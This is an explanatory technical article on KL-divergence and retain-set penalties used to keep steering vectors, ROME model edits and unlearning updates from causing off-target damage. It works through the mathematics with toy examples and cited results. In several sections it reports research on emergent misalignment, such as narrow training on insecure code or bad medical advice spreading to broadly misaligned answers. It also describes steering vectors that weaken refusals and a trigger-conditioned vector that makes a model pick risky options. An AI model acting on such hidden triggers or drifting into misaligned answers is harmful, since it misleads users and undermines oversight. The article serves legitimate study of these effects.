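# KL-divergence and retain-set penalties for steering vectors, model edits and unlearning

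## What does a preservation penalty do, and what is it made of?

Developers can change one behaviour of a trained language model by training only a small set of numbers, such as a vector that shifts the model's internal state or an edit to a single weight matrix. The change often affects prompts it wasn't meant to affect. A common remedy is a preservation penalty, an extra term in the training loss that grows as the model's outputs on a chosen set of prompts move away from what they were before. Many such penalties use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

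*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used several editing methods to make GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, place the physicist Pierre Curie in medicine. The researchers then prompted the edited models about Robert Millikan, another physicist, whom the edits did not mention. The unedited model described Millikan as an astronomer, which is wrong but close. After edits by KnowledgeEditor and MEND, two auxiliary networks that predict a weight change from the new fact, the model placed Millikan in medicine too, and one continuation described him attending medical school. Across 7,500 test edits, Meng and colleagues used prompts about similar subjects to measure how often the true answer stayed more probable than the inserted one. The rate was 78.1% for the unedited model, 30.9% after KnowledgeEditor edits and 37.9% after MEND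 edits.

Off-target damage means any unintended change in a model's behaviour or abilities beyond the target, and the change to Millikan's career is a mild example. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that vectors built to steer traits such as power-seeking or self-awareness also weakened a model's refusals of harmful requests. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, trained models to stop refusing in one domain and saw refusals drop in unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found a more dramatic effect after training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time,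 against 0% before. They used ordinary fine-tuning, so the result shows how far the effects of a narrow change can spread rather than what a small intervention does.

Damage tends to be worst for knowledge closely related to the target. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) taught models the biographies of 200 invented authors and then tried to make the models forget a few. When Llama-2-7B unlearned 5% of this material, its answers about the other invented authors deteriorated sharply, those about real authors less so, and those about general world facts hardly at all.

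### What the training changes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The result is the next-token distribution. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2.0, 0.75 and 0.05 give probabilities of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Everything the model writes comes from such distributions, so they are a natural place to look for drift.

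The intervention parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, such as the entries of a steering vector **v**. At run time, the vector changes a layer's activation **h** to **h** + *k***v**, where *k* sets the strength. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) adds the vector at every token position, and *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) analyses steering as an offset that is the same in every context, which partly explains why its effects spread. A penalty can shape the vector itself only if an optimiser is fitting it, and many steering vectors are instead computed by averaging activations.

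A rank-one edit adds the outer product of two vectors to one weight matrix, giving *W* + **ab**ᵀ. The edited matrix maps an input **k** to *W***k** + **a**(**b**ᵀ**k**), so the edit changes the output in proportion to the overlap between **k** and **b**. The edit can therefore also partly affect inputs that resemble the edited subject. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method from Meng and colleagues, works this way.

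An unlearning update usually changes many of the model's weights, or an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights attached to the model. It is trained on the forget set, the examples whose influence or content the developer wants to remove. The simplest method, gradient ascent, raises the model's loss on those examples, where ordinary training would lower it, and does nothing to protect the rest of the model's behavior.

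### The loss

Call the unmodified model the reference model, with next-token distribution *p*₀, and write *p*_φ for the model with intervention parameters φ in place. The retain set *R* holds the prompts or texts on which behaviour should stay as it was. The general loss is then

$$L(\phi) = L_{\text{target}}(\phi) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{s \in R}\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid s_{<i}) \,\|\, p_\phi(\cdot \mid s_{<i})\big)$$

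The target loss rewards the change the developer wants. The penalty compares both models' distributions at each position *i* of each retain text *s*, given the tokens before it, then averages over positions and texts and multiplies the average by the weight λ. Maini and colleagues use nearly the same loss in a baseline they call KL Minimization. Their target loss is the ordinary training loss on the forget set with its sign flipped, and λ is 1.

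If training starts from the unmodified model, the penalty and its gradient are both zero, so the first step serves only the target objective. The penalty starts to oppose changes only once the outputs on the retain set have begun to move.

For distributions *p* and *q* over the same tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose the reference model gives the three toy tokens probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the modified model gives them (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). With natural logarithms, which make the unit the nat, the original-to-modified KL is

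0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.236 − 0.081 − 0.069 ≈ 0.085.

Single terms can be negative, but the sum never is, and it reaches zero only when the distributions are equal. Swap them, so that the modified model's probabilities do the weighting, and the modified-to-original KL comes out at

0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.168 + 0.122 + 0.139 ≈ 0.092.

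The gap is small here, but it can become very large when one model gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the other.

In this example, the most probable token is the same before and after. Model editing work commonly measures locality, which the survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) defines as the expected agreement between the edited and original model's outputs on inputs outside the edit's scope. If the output is simply the top token, locality is unchanged here, although the first token has lost two sevenths of its probability. KL reflects such a shift even when the top token stays the same, and it has a gradient, so an optimiser can reduce it.

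### Why not simply train on the retain text?

Unlearning methods commonly use either cross-entropy or KL divergence as the retain loss. *Leak@k* (2025) describes cross-entropy as typical, while *CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls the KL version widely used. Of the baselines that Maini and colleagues test, two use cross-entropy on the retain set and one uses KL.

Cross-entropy at a position is minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the token that comes next. It does not depend on how the remaining probability is spread over the other tokens. In the earlier toy distributions, if the retain text continues with the first token, the loss rises from 0.36 to 0.69 and training counteracts the drift. If the text continues with the third token, the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.61, and the same drift counts as an improvement. The KL divergence is 0.085 nats in both cases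 because it does not depend on which token comes next in the text.

The gradient of the original-to-modified KL with respect to the modified model's logits is *p*_φ − *p*₀, which is zero when the two models agree. The cross-entropy gradient is *p*_φ minus a vector with a 1 at the observed token and 0 elsewhere. When both models assign probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the first token is observed, this gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Cross-entropy therefore keeps training the modified model on the retain text even when it hasn't drifted from the original.

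If the next token is sampled from the reference model's own distribution, the expected cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus that distribution's entropy, which is fixed. In the example, this is 0.085 + 0.802 = 0.887. Cross-entropy on text sampled from the reference model is therefore a noisy version of the KL penalty, with one draw per position. Text written by people follows a different distribution, so on that text the two losses differ by more than a constant, even on average.

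The choice between a KL penalty and cross-entropy depends on what "preserve" should mean. A KL penalty preserves mistakes along with everything else, so on a prompt about Millikan it would keep GPT-2 XL predicting the mistaken "astronomer". De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, defend this on the practical grounds that people may have analysed and tested the existing predictions at length, and other software may rely on the probabilities themselves. Training with a KL penalty also requires the reference model's outputs, either from a frozen copy or from storage, while cross-entropy needs only the text.

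### What the formula leaves open

The formula doesn't specify which retain prompts to use or which token positions to count. Maini and colleagues average over each retain text from its second token onward, whereas ROME compares the two models on a single short prompt about the edited subject. The text can also be either fixed or generated by the steered model. With a fixed retain text, the gradient is straightforward. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) starts from the divergence over whole responses generated by the steered model. This divergence splits into a sum of per-token divergences, but its gradient must also account for how the vector changes which responses are generated. Estimating that part by sampling can be very noisy, so the method substitutes an easier quantity.

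The order of the two distributions varies from paper to paper, sometimes without comment, so it is safer to check the equation than to rely on the text. Maini and colleagues use original-to-modified KL. Yang and colleagues credit the penalty to them but reverse the order. Stickland and colleagues, who train the model's weights to tolerate steering rather than training the vector, also use modified-to-original KL. De Cao and colleagues describe their divergence as running from the updated model to the original, but their formula weights the log ratios by the original model's probabilities.

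The effect of λ depends on which loss it multiplies. A larger λ means more preservation in *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025), where it multiplies the retain loss, but less in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), where it multiplies the forget loss.

Li and Kasneci use three different divergences in a method that removes a harmful component from an existing steering vector. On harmful prompts, they compare the unsteered and steered models over four tokens of continuation, counting only tokens typical of a refusal, such as "I" and "cannot", and weighting them by the unsteered model's probabilities. On benign prompts, they count the same refusal tokens but reverse the divergence, so the steered model's probabilities are the weights. To protect the steering effect, they use the whole vocabulary over 16 tokens and penalize distance from the model steered with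 the original vector. A sum over a few selected tokens can go below zero, so it is not a true KL divergence. Li and Kasneci exploit this on harmful prompts, where the loss keeps falling as refusals become more likely than they were in the unsteered model.

### Where the idea came from

The penalty predates language-model editing and comes from knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's output probabilities. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) credits Li and Hoiem's *Learning without Forgetting* (2016) with bringing distillation into continual learning, in which networks learn tasks one after another. Li and Hoiem wanted to teach an image classifier a new task without data from the old ones. They ran the original network on the new task's images, recorded its outputs for the old tasks, and trained the updated network to reproduce those outputs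 while it learned the new task. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) writes this as a KL divergence from the frozen old model to the current one, after dividing the logits by 2 to flatten both distributions, so that less likely classes count for more. A weight balanced the old tasks against the new one, much as λ does now. The new task's images served as the retain set, and they could be a poor sample of the old tasks.

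In *Editable Neural Networks*, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to editing. They trained networks so that a few gradient steps could later correct a single mistake, and their loss included an original-to-edited KL term with its own weight. On a small image-classification benchmark, the average change in test error caused by one edit fell from 1.77 to 0.86 percentage points. The training also included a term for successful edits, so the improvement can't be attributed to the KL term alone.

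A year later, De Cao and colleagues framed preservation as a constraint. KnowledgeEditor had to make the edit while keeping the summed KL divergence on other inputs below a margin, and they turned that constraint into a weighted penalty for training. Whenever the editor succeeded on more than 90% of edits, they cut the margin by a fifth. They also trained a version that limited the size of the weight change instead. With the KL constraint, the edited models kept 98.1% of their other predictions in fact-checking and 98.7% in question answering, compared with 45.1% and 46.7% with the limit on weights. This is strong evidence for constraining outputs within this editor, but it doesn't show that every limit on weights preserves predictions poorly. Fine-tuning only the first layer under a cap on weight changes kept 99.4% in fact-checking, although the new answer carried over to only 40% of paraphrases.

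MEND, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, also trains its editor with a KL penalty between the original and edited models. Both editors that changed Robert Millikan's field to medicine were therefore trained with a preservation penalty. The penalty probably failed to prevent this error because of how the retain inputs are chosen. Mitchell and colleagues draw theirs independently of the fact being edited, so that they will almost always concern something else. Meng and colleagues found almost no damage to such unrelated facts. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of unrelated questions correctly before editing, 24.9% after KnowledgeEditor and 24.1% after MEND. The damage was to facts about subjects similar to Curie, which a random draw would seldom have included.

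## What does ROME's essence term protect?

Meng and colleagues added the essence term, a KL penalty, to ROME to preserve the model's understanding of what kind of thing the edited subject is. For an edit that moved Pierre Curie into medicine, the term compares the edited and original models on a single prompt, "Pierre Curie is a". GPT-2 XL still placed Robert Millikan in astronomy after this edit, but the essence term wasn't the reason, because its prompt has nothing to do with Millikan. The formula that writes the edit into the weights includes a separate protection for facts about other subjects.

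### A layer as a key-value memory

Each transformer layer contains an MLP, a small network that processes every token position separately. Its first matrix and a nonlinearity turn the incoming state into a long vector *k*. Its second matrix *W* multiplies *k* to produce *Wk*, which the layer adds to the model's running state. ROME treats *W* as a memory in which *k* is a key that identifies the subject and *Wk* is the value stored under it, and an edit changes the value for one key.

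Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 facts, added noise to the subject's name and then restored one internal state at a time. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer-15 state at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring ten layers of MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name, and they chose layer 18 for ROME's edits.

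Editing the output at the subject's name can change more than one property of the subject. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model processes the name before it reaches "is in downtown", so the output at the name can't depend on which property the text mentions next. The same output is used for prompts about the tower's city, height, architect and other properties. If an edit replaces that output to change the city, the other properties may change too.

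To change the Space Needle's location to Paris in the model, ROME first computes the tower's key, *k*\*. It places short passages of model-generated text before the name, reads the key at the name's last token each time and averages these keys so that the edit will work in different contexts. Meng and colleagues used 20 passages, each five or ten tokens long. Without the passages, ROME's overall score, which is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the edited prompt, on its paraphrases and on prompts about similar subjects, fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

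### Finding the new value

ROME then searches for the new value, *v*\*. It keeps all the weights fixed, replaces the MLP's output at the end of the name with a free vector *z*, and adjusts *z* by gradient descent. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o_* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P_0(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here *o*\* is the new answer, "Paris", *p* is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the *x*ⱼ are the passages placed before it. The essence prompt *p*′ is "Space Needle is a". *P*₀ is the reference model's distribution, and *P*_z is the distribution with *z* in place. The paper's equation leaves out λ, the weight on the KL term, but its appendix gives the value as 100. Gradient descent runs for at most 20 steps and stops early if the total loss falls to 0.05.

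The first term falls as "Paris" becomes more likely, and many different vectors can achieve that. Some might change little besides the location, while others might make the model treat the Space Needle like a city. The essence term is meant to penalize the second kind.

Suppose the original model continues "Space Needle is a" with "tower" 60% of the time, "landmark" 39% and "city" 1%. One candidate for *z* raises "tower" to 98% and lowers "landmark" to 1%, leaving "city" at 1%. Another leaves "tower" at 60% but lowers "landmark" to 2% and raises "city" to 38%. The modified-to-original KL, which ROME uses, is 0.44 nats for the first candidate and 1.32 for the second. The original-to-modified KL would be nearly the same for both, at 1.13 and 1.12. ROME's choice of direction therefore penalises new descriptions of the subject more heavily than the loss of old ones, which suits a term meant to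 stop the subject from becoming something else.

### Writing the value into the weights

Once ROME has *v*\*, it calculates the new matrix *Ŵ* directly. Let the columns of *K* be keys that the layer already handles, and the columns of *V* their values. *Ŵ* is the matrix that keeps *ŴK* as close as possible to *V* in squared error while satisfying *Ŵk*\* = *v*\* exactly.

Meng and colleagues assume that the existing *W* is already the best least-squares fit, which means that *WKK*ᵀ = *VK*ᵀ. With the new condition, and a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers to enforce it, this becomes *ŴKK*ᵀ = *VK*ᵀ + Λ*k*\*ᵀ. Subtracting one equation from the other and writing *C* for *KK*ᵀ gives

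$$(\hat{W} - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^T, \qquad \hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The assumption about *W* is an idealisation, since the model learned the matrix by predicting text, not by fitting a list of keys and values. But the formula holds without this assumption, because minimising the squared change in the layer's outputs, ‖(*Ŵ* − *W*)*K*‖², under the same condition gives the same update.

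On this reading, the keys behind *C* work much like a retain set. Meng and colleagues estimate *C* from 100,000 keys taken from all the tokens in randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. Among the matrices that store the new value exactly, the formula picks the one that least disturbs the layer's outputs on that sample. It needs no penalty weight because the new value must be stored exactly. It measures disturbance inside one layer, whereas a KL penalty measures it in the model's predictions.

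For any other key *k*, the layer's output changes by

$$(\hat{W} - W)\,k = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The fraction on the right is the share of the Space Needle's change that *k* also receives. Suppose keys have only two entries, and the first is much more active than the second in Wikipedia text, so that *C* has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let the Space Needle's key be (1, 1). A common word with the key (1, 0) then receives 20% of the change, whereas it would receive 50% if the update ignored *C*. The drawback is that a rarer key, (0, 1), receives 80% instead of 50%. Another Seattle landmark with the key (1, 0.9) receives 92%, so *C* does little to protect subjects whose keys closely resemble the edited subject's.

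The Space Needle's own key always receives 100% of the edit, whatever *C* contains. If *v*\* describes a city in Paris instead of a tower in Paris, the formula stores that wrong description. Only the essence term discourages this. Its KL can't reflect how the later update will affect other keys, because no weights change while gradient descent adjusts *z*.

### What the scores measure

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of false facts to which the original model assigns low probability. ROME did little harm on prompts about similar subjects, whereas KnowledgeEditor and MEND did a lot. ROME's score on these prompts, called the neighbourhood score, was 75.4%, compared with 78.1% before editing. The new answer was also more probable than the old one on nearly all of the edited prompts and on 96.4% of paraphrases.

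Fine-tuning one layer was less selective. It reached 87.9% on paraphrases, but its neighbourhood score fell to 40.4%. Capping how far each weight could move raised the neighbourhood score to 70.3% but lowered the paraphrase score to 48.7%. On GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, ROME also lowered the neighbourhood score only slightly, from 83.0% to 78.9%.

These results are good, but they are mainly evidence for the choice of key and for *C*. Every neighbourhood prompt concerns another subject, so the score can't show whether the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. The automatic measures of generated text don't show this either. One compares the text's vocabulary with Wikipedia articles about subjects that share the new property, and the other detects repetition, so a model that described the Space Needle as a restaurant in Paris might do well on both.

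Fifteen volunteers compared texts from 50 edits and tended to find ROME's more consistent with the new fact than those from capped fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. The automatic scores had missed this difference in fluency. The volunteers didn't rate whether the subject had remained the same kind of thing.

### Drift that remained

The direct evidence on essence drift is a small set of generated texts. Meng and colleagues describe the problem as hard to detect with numbers and easier to see by reading. In their first example, they used capped fine-tuning to make GPT-2 XL place Liberty Island in Scotland. The model then described the island as a university, with a campus that housed the University of Edinburgh's medical school. The ROME-edited model listed Loch Lomond among the island's surroundings, which fits the edit without changing what the island is.

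ROME did cause drift in GPT-2 XL when it changed the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft. One continuation described *Sonic Drift 2* as a product that Microsoft had used for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. In another, a studio called Playdead was developing it under a former Microsoft employee, so the subject could still be a game. After the same edit, GPT-J still described *Sonic Drift 2* as a game. Meng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J preserves a subject's nature better because it has more capacity, though a few examples can't establish that.

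Drift is sometimes hard to tell apart from a misinterpreted edit. One edit stated that Frank Jakobsen plays "pastoral", meaning the style of music. After the ROME edit, GPT-2 XL described him as an author of pastoral novels, and GPT-J described him as grazing livestock in meadows. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of the word. Whatever the cause, the essence term didn't prevent the change in his occupation.

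These examples can't show how much drift the term prevents, because every ROME edit in the comparison included it and the other editors differ from ROME in several ways. A direct test would repeat the edits with λ set to zero and count how often the subject became something else. Without that test, the term is supported only by the reasoning behind it, not by a measured benefit.

### A weight of 100 or 0.0625

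It is also unclear how strongly the term acts in practice, because the reported weights differ by a factor of 1,600. Meng and colleagues give 100. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, report 0.0625 and ran ROME with the public settings of EasyEdit, an open-source library of editing methods. They edited layer 5 of newer models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so some difference in the best weight would be unsurprising, but a factor of 1,600 is enough to change what the term does.

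In the toy example, the candidate that turned the tower partly into a city had a KL of 1.32 nats, which adds 132 to the loss at a weight of 100 and 0.08 at a weight of 0.0625. Raising the probability of "Paris" from 1% to 50% lowers the other term by 3.9, so the penalty would rule out this candidate at the heavier weight but hardly discourage it at the lighter one. Optimization stops early when the total loss reaches 0.05, which requires a KL of at most 0.0005 nats at a weight of 100, or 0.8 nats at 0.0625.

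One public implementation of ROME shows no sign that the gap comes from how the software scales the two terms. It averages the negative log-probability over the new answer's tokens and over the prompts. It sums the KL over the whole vocabulary on the one essence prompt, without dividing by the vocabulary's size, and multiplies the result by a weight from a settings file. The order of the two distributions in the KL also matches the paper.

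The same code measures the KL at a different position from the one in the paper. It runs the model on "Space Needle is a" but takes the distributions from the last token of the name, where the model predicts the word right after "Needle". The model reads from left to right, so "is a" can't affect that prediction. The penalty therefore keeps the probabilities of continuations such as "is", "was" or "in" steady, not the choice between "tower" and "city". It probably still limits drift, since the new value feeds directly into that prediction, but it tests whether the subject's nature is preserved less specifically than the formula suggests.

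Besides the KL term, ROME restrains *v*\* with weight decay, and its code caps the length of the change to the MLP's output. In the EasyEdit settings that Jeong and colleagues report, the cap is four times the length of the original output. When an edit preserves the subject well, these limits may be partly responsible, which is another reason to test ROME without the KL term.

If Meng and colleagues did use a weight of 100 on the prompt in their equation, the Microsoft Office example shows that drift can occur despite a strict penalty. The text in that example continued a prompt about who sells *Sonic Drift 2*, and the essence term covers only "Sonic Drift 2 is a". The model's answers to other prompts can change even if its predictions on that one match perfectly.

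### Many edits in a row

Developers who want to correct many facts often edit the same model repeatedly. The essence term gives little protection in this case because it covers only one subject during one edit. When ROME edits the next fact, the loss no longer includes the Space Needle, although the update changes the same matrix. The code also records a new reference distribution from the current model at the start of each edit, so the term penalizes departures from a distribution that already includes any damage from earlier edits.

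The KL term also doesn't directly limit the size of the weight change. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) studied single edits that immediately break a model. After such an edit, the model may repeat one word endlessly, and it loses its ability to do other tasks. These edits involved unusually large matrix updates. Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause in ROME's optimisation objective but found none.

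The cause lay in the code for the final step. The derivation uses the averaged key *k*\* throughout, but the original code replaced it in two places with *k*ₚ, the key from the bare prompt without any text before it:

$$\Delta = (v_* - W k_p)\,\frac{k_*^T C^{-1}}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_p}$$

In the correct formula, the denominator has the same key on both sides of *C*⁻¹, so it is always positive. With two different keys it can come close to zero, which probably explains the huge updates. In the two-entry example, suppose the bare prompt gives the key (1, −0.2) while the averaged key is still (1, 1). The denominator falls from 1.25 to 0.05, and the update becomes 25 times as large for the same difference in values. The essence term can't prevent this, because ROME chooses *v*\* before it computes the update.

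Gupta and colleagues tried two repairs. Their r-ROME uses the averaged key everywhere, and p-ROME uses the bare-prompt key everywhere. They tested each version on 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, first as separate edits and then one after another in the same model.

| Version | Setting | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ROME | Separate edits | 99.9% | 96.3% | 75.8% |
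| r-ROME | Separate edits | 99.7% | 99.1% | 80.6% |
| p-ROME | Separate edits | 99.9% | 97.0% | 80.0% |
| Original ROME | 5,000 in a row | 62.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% |
| r-ROME | 5,000 in a row | 97.9% | 96.2% | 59.5% |
| p-ROME | 5,000 in a row | 99.9% | 94.1% | 52.6% |

Consistent keys removed the sudden collapse. With the original code, GPT-J lost its performance on other language tasks almost immediately, but with r-ROME it kept most of its ability throughout the sequence of edits. The benefit for separate edits depended on the model, and on GPT-2 XL r-ROME raised the neighbourhood score only from 75.8% to 76.4%.

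Even with the repair, editing still damaged the model, though more slowly. The neighbourhood score compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model that had lost all the relevant knowledge could still score around 50%. After 5,000 edits, p-ROME scored close to 50%, although it had retained almost every inserted fact. Gupta and colleagues regard gradual degradation as an inherent limitation of ROME. Newer models were also vulnerable. Jeong and colleagues found that 3,000 ROME edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct left only 1% of unrelated predictions unchanged.

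Later methods tried to make repeated editing safer by changing how the new values enter the weights. *Mass Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues) introduced MEMIT, which makes many edits at once and spreads the changes over several layers. AlphaEdit also edits several layers, and it projects each update into directions that should leave preserved knowledge unchanged. AlphaEdit still uses a KL term while searching for the new values. In the EasyEdit settings that Jeong and colleagues report, that term has a weight of 0.0625, the same as for ROME.

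## Can a penalty keep a trained steering vector narrow?

A ROME edit acts in proportion to how closely a key matches the edited subject's key, but a steering vector is the same for every prompt. If a vector makes a model give bad medical advice, that vector is added at the same layer whether the user asks about a rash or a mortgage. For it to change only the medical answers, the later layers must respond to it differently in the two cases.

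Without a penalty, training often produces a steering vector that also changes behaviour outside the training task. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* describes a vector optimised on a single training example to produce one piece of harmful code. It also made harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions more likely. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and Betley and colleagues found it after training GPT-4o on insecure code.

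### How a constant vector can act selectively

If the layers above the vector were linear, adding **v** would shift the logits by the same amounts on every prompt. They aren't linear, and attention is one place where a constant can have a conditional effect. In an attention layer, each position forms a query and compares it with the keys of the positions before it. The larger the product of query and key, the more information the position takes from there. Leaving out normalisation, adding **v** to the activation **h** changes the score for an earlier position *j* to

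$$(W_Q(h+v))\cdot k_j = (W_Q h)\cdot k_j + (W_Q v)\cdot k_j$$

The shift in the query, *W*_Q**v**, is the same on every prompt, but the second term is large only where a key aligns with that shift. A vector could therefore make the model attend more to words such as "dose" or "symptom" and have little effect on prompts without them.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found behaviour of this sort in Gemma 3 12B. They trained a vector to make the model pick the risky option if the prompt contained a trigger and the safe option otherwise. They added the vector to the last token before the answer whether or not the trigger was present, and the model still chose correctly on nearly all new examples of the same kind. When they restored the unsteered model's queries at that token in every layer, the trigger stopped working. They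 present this as preliminary evidence that attention gates the vector's effect. The learned condition was also shallow, because the steered model did badly when asked whether it had such a trigger.

Vectors computed by averaging activations also act differently on different prompts, in ways nobody chose. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of the intended one. A vector's effect can therefore already vary a lot with context, and training has to make it vary with the subject matter.

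### The training loop

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a steering vector without a preservation term in the loss. The model's weights stay frozen. Each training step runs the model on a prompt with the vector **v**, scaled by a strength α, added at one layer, and computes the cross-entropy on the desired response. The gradient is backpropagated through the later layers, and the Adam optimiser updates **v**. Researchers usually choose the final α after training by trying several values, which takes hundreds of sampled responses for each vector. Bao and colleagues instead train α together with **v**.

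A preservation penalty adds two forward passes to each step:

1. Run the model with the vector on target examples and compute the target loss.
2. Run it without the vector on retain texts and record the next-token distributions *p*₀.
3. Run it with the vector on the same retain texts to get *p*_v.
4. Add the weighted KL divergence between the two to the target loss.
5. Backpropagate the total and update the vector alone.

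The second pass doesn't require another copy of the model, because the model without the vector is the reference model. An adapter doesn't require a second copy either. *em unsafe diy narrow*, the page for an adapter meant to give unsafe advice only about do-it-yourself jobs, describes switching the adapter off to get the reference outputs. Because the retain texts are fixed, the loop also avoids the noisy gradient that *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* has to work around.

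With original-to-modified KL, the penalty's gradient at one position is *J*ᵀ(*p*_v − *p*₀), where the matrix *J* describes how the logits respond to small changes in **v**. Because the weights receive no gradient, the penalty can't train the later layers not to respond to the vector on retain prompts. It can only move the vector towards directions to which those layers already respond weakly on those prompts.

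Such a direction may also change the target less effectively. Suppose one unit along direction A lowers the medical loss by 1 and produces a KL divergence of 0.5 nats on the retain set, while one unit along B lowers the loss by 0.2 and produces 0.002 nats. For small vectors, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the length. Lowering the medical loss by 1 therefore takes either one unit of A or five units of B, which produce only about 0.05 nats. Without a penalty, gradient descent mostly follows A because the loss falls five times as fast in that direction. Under a heavy penalty, it mostly follows B and needs a longer vector to get the same effect.

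Another way to limit a vector is to add it at only a few prompt tokens and not while the model writes its answer, as Bao and colleagues do. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering a model towards chosen concepts, these vectors outperformed ones added at every token when used with their training scheme. They also better balanced preserving general ability with resisting attempts to undo the steering. But the vector still acts on every prompt, so this doesn't make it specific to a subject.

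### Bad medical advice and nothing else

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of the penalty in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They trained a chat model on bad medical advice and tried to stop it from becoming misaligned on anything else. They compared a steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter, each at layer 24 of the 48-layer model.

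In the first account of the experiments, training on 6,000 examples without a penalty produced bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Experts who had been asked in a pre-registered survey to predict the effects of such training did not foresee the broad misalignment.

The researchers first tried to keep the change narrow by mixing in good advice from other domains, but this didn't work. When bad medical advice was a sixth of the data, the model still became broadly misaligned. With smaller shares of bad advice, it learned neither the narrow nor the general behaviour well. Misaligned general answers fell to 0% only at a dilution of 1 to 12, when the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

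They then replaced the mixture with a KL penalty. To build the retain set, GPT-4o turned each medical example (a question, a correct answer and an incorrect answer) into a closely parallel example in another domain, such as finance. The loss combined cross-entropy on the bad medical answers with the KL divergence from the original chat model on the retain set. The trained models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general evaluation questions. The method worked for the vector and both adapters.

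| Training | Bad medical advice | Misaligned general answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Diluted 1:12 with good advice from other domains | below 5% | 0% |
| With a KL penalty on other domains | up to 65% | 0% |

The retain set included both correct and incorrect answers, which was probably important. On a text that contains bad financial advice, the penalty keeps the model's predictions the same as before, including the low probability it assigns to the next harmful word. If the set contained only correct answers, the penalty would constrain the model's predictions only in contexts without bad advice.

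Comparing the KL penalty with data mixing doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the two methods also weight it very differently. Mixing in good advice is equivalent to adding a cross-entropy retain loss weighted by the mixing ratio, so a ratio of 1 to 12 gives a weight of about 12. The best narrow steering vector used a KL weight of 1,000,000. A cross-entropy loss with that weight would overwhelm the medical examples, but KL can be weighted this heavily because its gradient is zero when the steered and original models have the same output distribution.

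How strongly a weight of 1,000,000 constrains the vector depends on how the code computes the penalty. If the code sums the KL terms over the vocabulary and averages over positions, a divergence of one millionth of a nat adds 1 to the loss, so the vector must leave the retain outputs almost unchanged. If the code also divides by the vocabulary size, then with 150,000 tokens the weight is equivalent to about 7 on the summed penalty.

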